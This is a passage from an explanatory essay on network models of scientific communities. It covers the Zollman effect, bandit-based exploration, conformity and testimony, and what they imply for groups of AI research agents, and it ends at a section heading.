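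Each agent could also keep rival theories in mind. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents that each held two theories of combustion, the old phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. Half observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and half observed the change in its mass. When the agents shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues suggest that AI systems for science should be able to hold and communicate about more than one theory. However, their agents receive observations regardless of what they believe, so the simulation does not test whether this ability would prevent a community from giving up on a theory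 too soon.

### Evidence from drug research

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for a related pattern in real science. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. They compared each claim with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the L1000 data showed an effect in the same direction. Of the claims, 55.6% replicated, against the 50.3% expected by chance.

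Most claims appeared in only one paper, which isn't enough to study how a community works. The main analysis therefore used 2,493 claims that were supported by several papers and concerned effects that held up across the robots' experimental conditions. A community counted as centralised if a few people had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replicating were about a third as high for claims from the most centralised communities as for claims from the least centralised ones (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). Claims also replicated more often when the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods or drew on different earlier literature.

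Danchev and colleagues estimated that a claim with many supporting papers was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper if only a centralised community had studied it. Pairs of papers with shared authors agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs by separate teams.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Reliable claims may attract independent teams because outside laboratories prefer to work on effects that are strong and easy to reproduce. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the robots' experiments, but this may miss other things that draw laboratories to a claim.

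The study also measured who wrote papers together, whereas the links in Zollman's networks represent who sees whose results. Teams with no authors in common could still read each other's papers. The findings therefore support having separate teams check a claim, which is compatible with publishing everything. Because the main sample contained only claims that several papers supported, it cannot show how often a well-connected community abandons a good hypothesis before anyone has tested it properly.

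## How the effect changes with difficulty, sample size and number of researchers

The better treatment is unusually hard to identify in Zollman's simulations, because they have about ten doctors at most and a difference of one cure in a thousand patients. He nevertheless wrote in a footnote to his 2007 paper that his ranking of the cycle, the wheel and the complete network held "for any setting of the parameters". Rosenstock and colleagues checked this in 2017 by running his model over a much wider range of settings.

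### A wider range of settings

They kept the old treatment's success rate at 0.5 and varied the new treatment's success rate (from 0.501 to 0.7), the number of patients each doctor treats per round (from 1 to 10,000) and the number of doctors (from 4 to 100). They focused on the cycle and the complete network because any benefit of having few links should appear when comparing those two. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times and measured the Zollman effect as the cycle's success rate minus the complete network's.

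| New treatment's success rate | Doctors | Patients per doctor per round | Cycle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 10 | 1,000 | About 8 points |
| 0.501 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.88 points |
| 0.51 | 10 | 1,000 | Under 2 points |
| 0.525 or more | 10 | 1,000 | None found |

Most of the effect disappears when the better treatment's success rate is 0.51, which is still only one extra cure per hundred patients. At 0.525 and above, both networks found the better treatment almost every time, so the ring only added delay.

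The effect returned with smaller batches of patients. With ten doctors and a success rate of 0.51, the gap grew as Rosenstock and colleagues cut the number of patients per round from 10,000 towards 10. A doctor needs about the same total number of patients to become sure of the answer, whatever the batch size. But with small batches she reconsiders her choice more often, so a short run of bad luck is more likely to turn her away from the better treatment, and on a complete network all the other doctors see the same results.

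The effect also fades in large communities. In a group of three, the cycle and the complete network are the same network, so there is no gap in their success rates. The gap reaches about eight percentage points with ten doctors and falls below one point with a hundred, where the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. But at that size the cycle took about 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network about 20, so doctors on the cycle treated nearly 200 million patients before they agreed, compared with two million on the complete network.

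Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the treatment will stay in use. Suppose an average of one doctor in ten uses the worse treatment during the ring's extra 1,957 rounds. The ring's lower risk of a permanent mistake would make up for this only if doctors went on treating the disease for about another 22,000 rounds. Zollman had already suggested in 2007 that a large enough network might gain a lot of speed for a small loss of accuracy.

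### The effect shrinks but does not reverse

Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the cycle. Where the cycle lost the advantage Zollman reported, the two networks appeared equally reliable, though Rosenstock and colleagues accept that a difference too small for their simulations to detect may remain.

Ten thousand runs are too few to show whether one network is slightly more reliable than the other. If each fails about once in a thousand runs, chance alone can easily make their measured success rates differ by nearly a tenth of a percentage point. With ten doctors, neither network can fail much less often than once in a thousand runs, because about one community in a thousand starts with every doctor's credence below one half. Nobody in such a community ever tries the new treatment, however the doctors are linked. In practice,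 an advantage too small to detect in 10,000 runs doesn't justify a long delay.

Even the ranking is a feature of greedy agents, since it can reverse when agents sometimes test the option they think is worse.

Rosenstock and colleagues also measured difficulty by how long the networks took to reach agreement, and compared this with the size of the effect. Wherever the effect was strong, agreement was slow. They concluded that the network matters only when the two options are hard to tell apart, because their success rates are close, there are few researchers or each round produces little data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* summarizes the current understanding of the effect the same way.

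### Why more data weakens the effect

Rosenstock and colleagues explained these patterns in words. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, ties them together.

Take Bala and Goyal's formula for the odds, with π written as 0.5 + ε. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, a cure adds about 4ε and a failure subtracts about 4ε. If the treatment really is better, M patients produce on average 2εM more cures than failures. The evidence from M patients therefore behaves as follows:

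average movement towards the truth = 2εM × 4ε = 8ε²M

typical variation through chance (standard deviation) = 4ε√M

signal over noise = 8ε²M / 4ε√M = 2ε√M

A round of results is almost as likely to mislead as to inform when the last number is far below 1, and very rarely misleads when that number is above about 3. The next table applies the formula to Zollman's success rate of 0.501 (ε = 0.001), with 1,000 patients per doctor and half the doctors testing the new treatment.

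| Doctors sharing all results | Patients given the new treatment per round | Signal over noise | Chance that the round's results favour the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 44% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 4.5 | About 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 500 million | 45 | Practically zero |

The formula also explains why a larger sample can make up for a smaller difference. Ten patients per round at a success rate of 0.51 give the same ratio as 1,000 patients per round at 0.501, so small batches should restore nearly all of Zollman's effect. A community needs roughly 1/ε² patients to reach a ratio of 2, which leaves about a 2% chance of a misleading round. That is 100 patients for an ε of 0.1, 10,000 for 0.01 and a million for 0.001.

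A doctor on a ring sees at most three batches per round, so her ratio never rises above 0.11, however large the community is. Large rings succeed instead because, like Bala and Goyal's infinite line, they contain many neighbourhoods whose luck is independent, and the better treatment can spread to the rest from one that keeps using it.

### What the optimists contribute

The extra data can't fully explain the results in the table. With 100 doctors on a complete network, the first round of results favors the worse treatment a third of the time, but fewer than 1% of Rosenstock and colleagues' communities ended up with that treatment.

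The doctors' starting opinions explain the rest. Evidence rarely counts heavily against a true claim. The chance that it ever cuts the odds on such a claim to 1/k of their starting value is at most 1/k, no matter how long the tests go on or who decides to run them. In a complete network, the doctors all give up on the better treatment only when the most optimistic of them does. If n doctors have starting credences drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in Zollman's simulations, the most optimistic doctor's credence is typically about n/(n + 1), or odds of n to 1. To bring her down to even odds, the evidence has to cut her odds to about 1/n of their starting value.

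Averaged over all possible starting credences, the complete network's chance of failure is therefore at most about 1/(n − 1). For ten doctors that is 11%, the same as the failure rate in the replication of Zollman's simulations. For 100 doctors it is 1.0%, and Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations failed 0.88% of the time. The failure rate comes close to this limit when each batch of results is weak, because the odds then fluctuate for many rounds and have many chances to fall below the line. With strong batches, the community usually settles the question in the first few rounds.

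The ceiling on a complete network's failure rate doesn't depend on ε. Making the treatments even more alike slows the community down but can't raise the failure rate of a complete network of ten doctors much above 11%. The ceiling also limits how much any sparse network can improve on the complete one, to at most about one percentage point for 100 doctors and a hundredth of a point for 10,000, however hard the question is.

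But this protection depends on having a few people who are almost certain from the start. If 100 doctors all begin with a credence of 0.6, the first round has a 17% chance of making them all give up the better treatment. For 1,000 such doctors the chance is about 2%, and for 10,000 it is negligible. A very large community therefore doesn't need anyone who is almost certain from the start, as long as its members all run their tests before they look at the results.

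### Results that arrive one at a time

That last condition matters because automated researchers need not work in rounds. Suppose many agents all start with a credence of 0.6, but they post their batches of 1,000 trials one after another, and each agent reads all the earlier results before choosing what to test. The odds move in small steps, and everyone stops testing the better option as soon as they fall below even. The group loses the better option in about six cases out of ten, whether it has a hundred agents or a million, because the agents stop before they produce the overwhelming evidence that a million of them could gather.

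*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. Its example is an online shop with two products. Customers arrive one by one, read all the earlier reviews, buy the product that looks better and leave a review. With some probability, all but a few of them buy the worse product, and that probability does not shrink towards zero as the number of customers grows. This can happen even though every review is shared, because later customers add almost nothing to what is known about the better product.

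So the figure of 45 for a million researchers applies when half a million tests finish before anyone changes course. A developer can arrange this by holding back results until a large first round is complete. If every agent instead sees each result immediately, the outcome depends on how many tests were already under way when the first discouraging results came in.

### How many researchers work on one question

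A million researchers would work on many different questions. If a developer divided them evenly among 100,000 questions, each question would have ten researchers, the size of the community Zollman simulated. If every question were as hard as his and the new option were always better, complete networks would lose the better option on about 11,000 questions and rings on about 3,000. Real group sizes vary widely. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the equations of fluid flow, while Chen and colleagues used teams of five.

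More agents also don't necessarily produce more data. M in the formula is the number of experiments, and experiments need laboratory equipment or computing time. A thousand agents that share enough computing power for 20 training runs a day get 20 results a day. With 20 trials, the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 2 only if ε is about 0.22, meaning one option succeeds 72% of the time and the other 50%. Inexpensive tests can be repeated many more times, which makes much smaller differences detectable, so the same group of agents might need a sparse network for animal experiments but not for software benchmarks.

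When the difference between two options is too small to detect easily, choosing the worse one often does little harm. But a treatment that saves one more patient in a thousand saves 10,000 more people if doctors give it to ten million. In research, small improvements can also add up when many of them go into the same product.

Other differences are large but appear late. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe a drug that does worse than its rival when taken alone but is highly beneficial in combination with another therapy. Early trials of such a drug would show, correctly and not through bad luck, that it is worse in the form tested. More trials of that kind would make the community more confident in dropping it, so a large M doesn't help. The signal-to-noise calculation assumes that the trials measure what the community wants to know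 and that their errors are independent. Correlated errors among agents would violate the second assumption.

The effect is therefore most likely to matter when few agents work on the same question and experiments are costly, or when agents with similar opinions read each result as it arrives. Any of these conditions can hold even when the total number of researchers is large.

### Stricter standards of evidence

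In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connectivity among scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published abstract, they dropped that phrase and instead asked whether and how such models can inform real communities. They argue in the paper that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models, so an effect that appears only in a small range of settings deserves less confidence than one that appears nearly everywhere. They still treat the effect as possible and worth investigating.

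They also raise an objection that would apply even if a community were known to face a hard question. In the model, cutting links helps when researchers are few, samples are small and theories are hard to tell apart. Good data are scarcest in those cases, so it seems odd to respond by letting each researcher see less of them. Wu and O'Connor add that the loss of efficiency can be huge, since researchers keep their different opinions only by going without useful results for a long time.

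Rosenstock and colleagues would rather share all results with everyone and require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They compare this requirement with the standards social scientists have adopted after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Researchers who are stubborn or who keep investigating both theories would also help.

The ceiling of 1/(n − 1) gives an idea of how well such a standard could work, although Rosenstock and colleagues did not simulate one. Suppose ten doctors on a complete network agree that anyone who has started using the new treatment will drop it only when her credence falls below 0.2, instead of 0.5. The odds then have to fall to a quarter of the old threshold before the last doctor gives up. By this estimate, the chance of losing the better treatment drops from about 11% to just under 3%, which is as low as on the ring, and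 the doctors still share every result.

The drawback is some extra testing when the new treatment is in fact worse. Bringing the doctors' credences down from 0.5 to 0.2 would take about 173,000 more patients. Five doctors still using the treatment would need about 35 rounds to treat that many, and about 170 fewer patients would be cured in total. Simulations by Frey and Šešelja (2020), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had a similar result. Fully connected communities did better than sparse ones when scientists were cautious about abandoning their current theory.

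### The case for limiting links anyway

The best reply is that a standard of evidence works only if people act on it, and they have reasons not to. A doctor whose credence has fallen to 0.3 would have to keep giving patients a treatment she thinks is probably worse. A scientist in the same position would have to spend another year on a theory she expects to fail. The harm in Zollman's model arises from what researchers choose to work on next, but most existing standards govern only what they may publish or claim. A field can therefore agree that a theory is "not yet refuted" while everyone in it works on something else.

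Each researcher would also prefer to let others do the unpromising tests. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) found that scientists who explore only as much as suits them individually explore too little for the community's good. Competition makes this worse. In a simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), giving credit to whoever publishes first led scientists to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. A sparse network avoids these problems because nobody has to act against her own judgement or agree with the others on how much evidence is enough.

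This reply is weaker than it may seem, because limiting links is also hard to do well. Wu and O'Connor point out that someone would have to know in advance how hard the question is. A standard that demands a fixed number of trials has a similar weakness. Ten thousand trials are usually enough to tell a success rate of 0.51 from one of 0.49, but too few to tell 0.501 from 0.499. A standard based on the strength of the evidence, like the threshold of 0.2, adjusts to the difficulty, but it requires researchers to judge how probable each result would be under each theory. They can do that for cure rates, but it is much harder for a theory that makes only loose predictions.

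Not everyone has to follow the stricter standard. Banihashem and colleagues showed that the losses in their model fall steeply if even a small fraction of customers are optimists, who judge each product by the highest quality its reviews still make plausible. Optimists keep trying a product with few reviews, because a few bad reviews can't rule out that it is good. Everyone else can stay greedy and benefit from the optimists' reviews.

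If AI agents follow an instruction to keep testing until the evidence reaches a set strength, full sharing is better than a sparse network, since it is about as reliable and much faster. But agents may misjudge how strong their evidence is, or drop a dull line of work despite the instruction. A developer can limit the links between agents in the software that delivers their messages, without relying on the agents' judgement. A sparse network is therefore a reasonable fallback for small groups working on hard questions when nobody can check how the agents weigh their results.

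## What changes when agents explore on purpose

A community of greedy doctors can permanently abandon a good treatment because none of them will use a treatment she thinks is worse. The simplest remedy is to leave some of their choices to chance. An agent that follows the ε-greedy rule usually picks the option with the best average result so far, but with a small fixed probability she tries another one. Most authors write ε for that probability, but here ε already stands for the gap between two success rates, so x will stand for the exploration rate.

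In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated groups of eight such agents. A safe option always pays 0. A risky option pays 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so a single trial has about a 46% chance of paying less than the safe option. Each agent averages the results she has seen, her own and her neighbours', and favours the risky option while its average is above 0. The score is the average payoff over all agents and rounds, so it includes what the agents lose while they are still learning. Zollman's 2007 score counted only the community's final choice.

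Agents in the cycle earned more than agents in the complete network when they explored little, as the Zollman effect would suggest, but less when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues later found the cycle ahead at x = 0.05 and the complete network ahead at x = 0.35.

### Why the ranking reverses

Suppose the risky option has a run of bad luck and its average falls below 0. On the complete network, all eight agents have seen the same results, so they all switch to the safe option. If x is 0, nobody tests the risky option again. If x is 0.05, each agent still tests it in one round out of twenty, so the group gets 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 batches of new results per round.

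On the cycle, some agents have probably missed the bad results. Suppose a mistaken agent has one neighbour who still favours the risky option. That neighbour tests it in 95% of rounds, and the agent and her other neighbour each test it in 5%, so she sees 1.05 batches per round on average. She will discover her mistake sooner than agents on the complete network, because she can learn from a neighbour who never made it.

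At x = 0.35 the complete network no longer needs such a person. Its eight mistaken agents together produce 2.8 batches per round and everyone sees every batch, while the mistaken agent on the cycle sees only 1.35 per round.

| Exploration rate | Complete network, all eight mistaken | Cycle, one neighbour still favours the risky option | Cycle, both neighbours still favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
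| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.35 | 2.8 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| x | 8x | 1 + x | 2 − x |

By this count, which is not in Kummerfeld and Zollman's paper, the complete network starts to do better at some value of x between 1/7 and 2/9. The count leaves out how far the average has fallen and how often each network gets into trouble, so the crossover in a simulation may lie elsewhere.

However, a high fixed exploration rate limits the long-run payoff. Agents with x = 0.35 keep choosing the safe option 35% of the time even after they all know that the risky one is better, so their payoff can't rise above 0.65. With x = 0.05, it can reach 0.95. Wu and O'Connor mention the usual solution of exploring a lot at first and less as results accumulate.

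Both differences between the networks shrink when the risky option is easier to recognise as the better one. Rosenstock and colleagues raised its mean payoff in steps from 1 to 4 and also tried a standard deviation of 3 instead of 9. Either change narrowed the gap at both exploration rates. Each agent ran 50 trials per round, and with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, about 22% of such batches make the risky option look worse than the safe one. Raising the mean to 4 reduces that share to fewer than one in a thousand, and lowering the standard deviation to 3 instead reduces it to about one in a hundred. The researchers ran only 100 simulations at each setting, so they may have missed a small remaining difference.

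### Why self-interested agents explore too little

An agent who tests an option she thinks is worse bears the expected loss alone, but everyone who sees the result can use it. Suppose the test lowers her expected payoff by 1 unit and the information is worth 0.3 units to each person who sees it, including her. On a complete network of ten, the information is worth 3 units to the group, but she gains only 0.3, so she won't run the test for her own sake. On a ring, only she and her two neighbors see the result, so the information is worth 0.9 units and the test isn't worth running even for the group. Extra links therefore increase the group's benefit from exploration without increasing the explorer's own.

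Kummerfeld and Zollman call science without outside direction the "scientific state of nature". It produces too little exploration, so they argue against the common view that scientists do best when left to themselves.

Economists study the same problem as strategic experimentation, in work that began with Bolton and Harris (1999) and Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). Their agents plan ahead, see one another's choices and results, and know that the others are planning too. In Keller, Rady and Cripps's model, a good risky option occasionally produces a success and a bad one never does. One success therefore proves that the option is good, and every month without one lowers everyone's credence that it is.

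For example, suppose the safe option yields 1 a year, and a good risky option produces a success worth 20 about once in ten years, or 2 a year on average. The agents discount future payoffs by 10% a year. An agent with credence p that the risky option is good expects 2p a year from using it, so she gives up 1 − 2p a year by testing it. Her chance of a success is about 0.1p a year, and after a success each agent can get 2 a year instead of 1. With 10% discounting, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today, so a year of testing is worth p to each agent who benefits. If she counts the benefit to N agents, she should stop testing when Np falls below 1 − 2p, which happens when p falls below 1/(2 + N).

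A greedy agent gives no weight to future benefits, so her N is 0. A self-interested agent who plans ahead counts only her own future benefits, so her N is 1, while a member of a team of ten counts the whole team's, so her N is 10. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.6, the chances of giving up a good option differ greatly among these kinds of agents.

| How the ten agents choose | Credence at which testing stops | Chance of giving up a good option |
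|---|---|---|
| Greedily | 0.50 | 67% |
| Each planning ahead for herself | 0.33 | 33% |
| Planning as a team | 0.08 | 6% |

The middle row assumes that all ten agents follow the same strategy. Each would prefer that the others do the testing, so they test less and less as their credence approaches 0.33, and it never falls below that. A lone researcher who planned ahead would also stop testing at 0.33. Ten self-interested agents who share every result are therefore no more likely to keep a good option than one agent working alone.

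People in laboratories behave in much this way. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had subjects play a game of this type and found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. Some subjects were "lonely pioneers", who tested the risky option while the rest of their group did not, and subjects switched back and forth more than the theory predicts.

Even when many agents each explore a little out of self-interest, the group may explore too little, as Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) proved in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. In their model, agents arrive one after another, see all earlier results, and each make a fixed number of choices, so an agent can use her first choice to improve her later ones. However many choices each agent has, there is a positive chance that the group gives up on the better option after a limited number of trials. This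 holds whether agents care about their total, best or worst result. An automated researcher that works in short sessions would face the same risk if it optimized only each session's own score.

### What sharing does for agents that explore

In a cooperative multi-agent bandit, the agents have a common goal and follow a rule that its designer chose for the good of the group. The standard rule is the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to options with few trials:

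index = average result so far + √(η / n)

Here n is how many times that option has been tried, and η sets the size of the bonus. The agent picks the option with the highest index, which makes her an optimist like those in the online-shop example. Bayesian optimisation often uses a similar bonus to search among very many options.

Suppose doctors have cured 500 of 1,000 patients with an old treatment and 9 of 20 with a new one. A greedy doctor compares 0.50 with 0.45 and chooses the old treatment. With η = 2, the indices are 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 for the old treatment and 0.45 + 0.32 = 0.77 for the new one, so a doctor who follows the rule tries the new one. If it keeps curing 45% of patients, its index drops below the old treatment's once about 220 patients have received it, and she switches back. UCB1, a widely used version of the rule, raises η in proportion to the logarithm of the total number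 of trials. The bonus for a neglected treatment therefore keeps growing until she tries it again.

Theorists judge such rules by their regret, the total payoff lost by not using the best option every time. Banihashem and colleagues give the standard bound for UCB1. Over T trials, with a gap of ε between the two options, regret is at most a constant times log T / ε, and no rule can do better by more than a constant factor. N agents who take turns and see every result are in effect one agent with NT trials, which gives these bounds for the whole group:

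with full sharing: constant × log(NT) / ε

without sharing: constant × N × log(T) / ε

For 100 agents with 10,000 trials each, log(NT) is 13.8 and N × log(T) is 921, so sharing cuts the bound by a factor of 67. The group needs to learn only once that an option is worse, instead of each agent learning it separately. If the gap between options is too small to detect in 10,000 trials, a different bound applies, and the reduction is closer to a factor of √N, or ten. Sharing also helps less if all the agents act at once, because they can't yet see one another's latest results.

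Banihashem and colleagues' greedy customers also act in turn and see every result, but their regret grows in proportion to T. If the customers begin with m reviews of each product and the gap is small compared with 1/√m, the chance that none of them ever buys the better product is at least a constant divided by √m. Quadrupling the initial reviews therefore only halves this minimum. Optimism helps a great deal, since the minimum chance of failure falls exponentially as η rises, but it stays above zero for any fixed η, which is why UCB1 has to keep raising η.

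The greedy customers and the UCB1 agents have the same flow of data and differ only in how they choose the next test. In bandit problems, a sparse network therefore helps only when a group's members explore too little, because withholding results compensates for the missing exploration. If they already explore enough, withholding honest and comparable results only leaves them with less information.

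### Do language models explore enough?

Early language models generally did not explore on purpose. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice between buttons with unknown payoffs. In the main task, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 tried the best button only a few times and then never chose it again, much as a greedy agent would. The only set-up that worked well across all their experiments combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a table of each button's average payoff. It failed without the table.

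Newer models can do well on such problems, but the names of the options can mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as UCB1, while OLMo-3.1 32B scored 0.29 to 0.47.

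Austin and colleagues then called the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. The rewards in these runs had no noise, so trying each option once would have revealed the best. Gemini was less affected, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27. Theories in a real field also have names and reputations, and models are trained on text about them. An agent may therefore neglect an unpopular theory before it has seen any results.

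*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) reports a harder test that resembles laboratory work. Each of five models had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. For each measurement, a model could try a new variant or re-test an earlier one. On a computer-generated set of variants, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14%. A simple scripted rule spent 24% and made a better final choice than any of the models. On data from one real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule, though that lead is uncertain.

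The models that re-tested too much had trouble thinking of new variants that would work. Giving them a list of untried variants made them explore more, while explaining how the variants were related changed their re-testing by at most five percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule but often chose its winner based on a single reading. This error is closer to that of Zollman's doctors, who also act on too little evidence, and a general instruction to explore more would not correct it.

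These models worked alone, with no tools and no memory beyond the record of their own experiments, so a better-equipped agent may do better. But the results give no reason to assume that agents explore the right amount on their own. They explore too little in some cases and too much in others, and the size of the error depends on the model and on how the task describes the options.

### Ordering agents to explore

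Wu and O'Connor describe two ways an ideally coordinated scientific community could explore. Every scientist could occasionally test an unpromising theory, or a few laboratories could always do so and report to the rest. Human scientists choose their own topics, but the operator of a group of AI agents can impose either arrangement.

An instruction in the prompt may not be enough to make an agent explore well. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes tests in which agents' only task was to explore their surroundings and gather useful information. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found only 28.5% of what the testers had marked as worth finding, and 18.8% after training on ordinary tasks. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks can thus weaken the habit of exploring, which a research group needs.

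It seems safer to put the exploration rule in the software around the model. According to a review in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) found that building a classical exploration algorithm into a language model can work much better than relying on a prompt. Nie and colleagues (2025) improved exploration with algorithmic support and with further training. *DORA Explorer* (2026) similarly uses a preset schedule, without training, to move a model from exploring to exploiting. An operator could also have a program, rather than the model, assign, say, one experiment in twenty to the option with the fewest trials.

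Such a program needs a list of options. UCB1 starts by trying each one, which is easy with two treatments but impossible with 160,000 protein variants and only 60 measurements. In open-ended research, somebody first has to think of the neglected theory. The models that re-tested too much failed at this step. The operator also has to decide how much to explore without knowing how much the options differ.

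Large groups also need some variety in their choices. If a thousand agents read the same results and apply the same upper-confidence-bound rule at the same moment, they will all run the same test. Thompson sampling avoids this by having each agent choose at random, picking each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. It has the same regret bound as UCB1, up to a constant.

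Finally, an operator can instruct only its own agents. If several companies work on the same question and publish their results, each would rather wait for the others to test the unpromising options. The companies then face the same free-rider problem as Keller, Rady and Cripps's agents, even if each company's agents explore as instructed.

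## What changes when agents pass on opinions, biased results or false results

In the models so far, agents report their results honestly and in full, and everyone who sees a result weighs it correctly. Real researchers also pass on opinions, copy their colleagues, distrust their rivals and sometimes mislead people. These habits change the effect of a link between two agents, and some reverse the ranking of sparse and dense networks.

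### Data, averages and testimony

In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated ten agents who try to find out whether a hypothesis is true. In every round, each agent runs a test that gives the right answer with a fixed probability between 0.51 and 0.9. Four groups use the same test results and differ only in how they communicate. In the first group, agents keep their results private, and in the second they share them in full. In the third, each agent's belief gives equal weight to her own evidence and the average belief of her neighbours. In the fourth, agents share only testimony. Each says whether she thinks the hypothesis is true, and her listeners treat that opinion as another test result.

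When agents read their evidence correctly, sharing raw results worked best and averaging worked second best. Testimony generally did worse than no communication, and it was the only method that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer.

For example, suppose all ten agents hear one another, and each test is right 60% of the time. About one time in six, at least six of the first ten tests come out wrong. The agents who ran those tests say that the hypothesis is false, and under the model's counting rule all ten agents then believe it is false. From then on, each agent hears nine wrong opinions per round, and her own new result can outweigh only one of them. The group never recovers, even though its members keep collecting evidence that favours the truth. If they shared their test results instead of their opinions, later rounds would usually correct the mistake.

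A sparse network offers some protection against runaway testimony, which Assaad notes is more likely in well-connected networks. On a ring, an agent between a believer and a doubter hears two opinions that cancel out, so her own tests decide which way she moves. But the published results are averages over networks with two to eight neighbours per agent, so they don't show how much density matters. Sharing test results is a better remedy than cutting links.

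Sharing raw data was no longer the best method when agents misread the data. Assaad gave each agent a fixed bias, so that some overrated the evidence for the hypothesis and others underrated it. If a test is right only 51% of the time, the largest bias makes an agent treat even a favourable result as evidence against the hypothesis. More data then takes that agent further from the truth, and on hard questions sharing raw results did worse than keeping them private. Averaging did best because opposite biases cancelled out, which would not happen if all the agents were biased in the same direction.

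These agents collect evidence whatever they believe, so the simulation doesn't settle how widely doctors who choose their own tests should share the results.

### Criticism and defence

Scientists also give reasons, which others can answer. Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer (2017) modelled each theory as a set of arguments that researchers discover one by one. An argument for one theory may undermine an argument for its rival, and researchers may later find a defence. They work on the theory that looks easiest to defend. In this model, better-connected communities were more efficient, as long as communication did not take up too much of their research time.

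One likely reason is that the answer to a misleading objection travels along the same links as the objection. Zollman's doctors, by contrast, can counter an unlucky result only with new trials.

Frey and Šešelja, in whose simulations cautious scientists did better when fully connected, kept closer to Zollman's 2010 model but changed its assumptions about how theories succeed, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. Whether extra links helped depended heavily on which assumptions were combined.

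The benefit of criticism also depends on whether agents can recognise a bad objection. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who denies that a book is in the library because the moon is made of cheese. A model that records only which argument attacks which would count this as a counter-argument. The paper's framework instead measures an argument's strength by how much more probable the argument is if the claim is true than if the claim is false, the same ratio the doctors apply to trial results.

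### Agents who want to conform

In the 1720s the physician Charles Maitland hesitated to inoculate patients against smallpox in front of his English colleagues, although he had overseen a successful inoculation in Turkey. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use this case to introduce a version of Zollman's model in which agents share all their data but also like to do what their neighbours do. Each agent chooses the treatment with the higher value:

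value = estimated success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other)

The number k measures how strongly doctors wish to conform. In a complete network of ten doctors with k = 0.1, if a doctor has two colleagues using the new treatment and seven using the old, the old treatment gains 0.5 for her and the new one loses 0.5. No difference in success rates can make up for that, so she uses the old treatment whatever she believes.

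On random networks of ten agents choosing between two treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.55, communities adopted the better treatment 96% of the time when k was 0.0005. When k was 0.1, they did so 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With five treatments and k = 0.5, communities found the best one in 19% of runs, slightly below the 20% expected by chance, compared with more than 88% when agents did not care about conforming.

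Sparse networks still do much better here. At k = 0.1, doctors on the ring reached the better treatment in 87% of runs, compared with 57% on the wheel. On a ring, a doctor at the border between the two treatments has one neighbour using each, so the social pressures cancel and she chooses by her own estimate of the success rates. The better treatment can spread across such borders. On a wheel, the doctor at the hub has the most influence on the others but is also under the most pressure from them.

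Having few links is not enough, though. Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. With strong enough conformity, the groups settled on different treatments in 25% to 50% of runs. The doctor at the end of the link may learn which treatment is better, but she keeps using the one her own group prefers, so her colleagues never see results from her on the better one.

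### Distrust and confirmation bias

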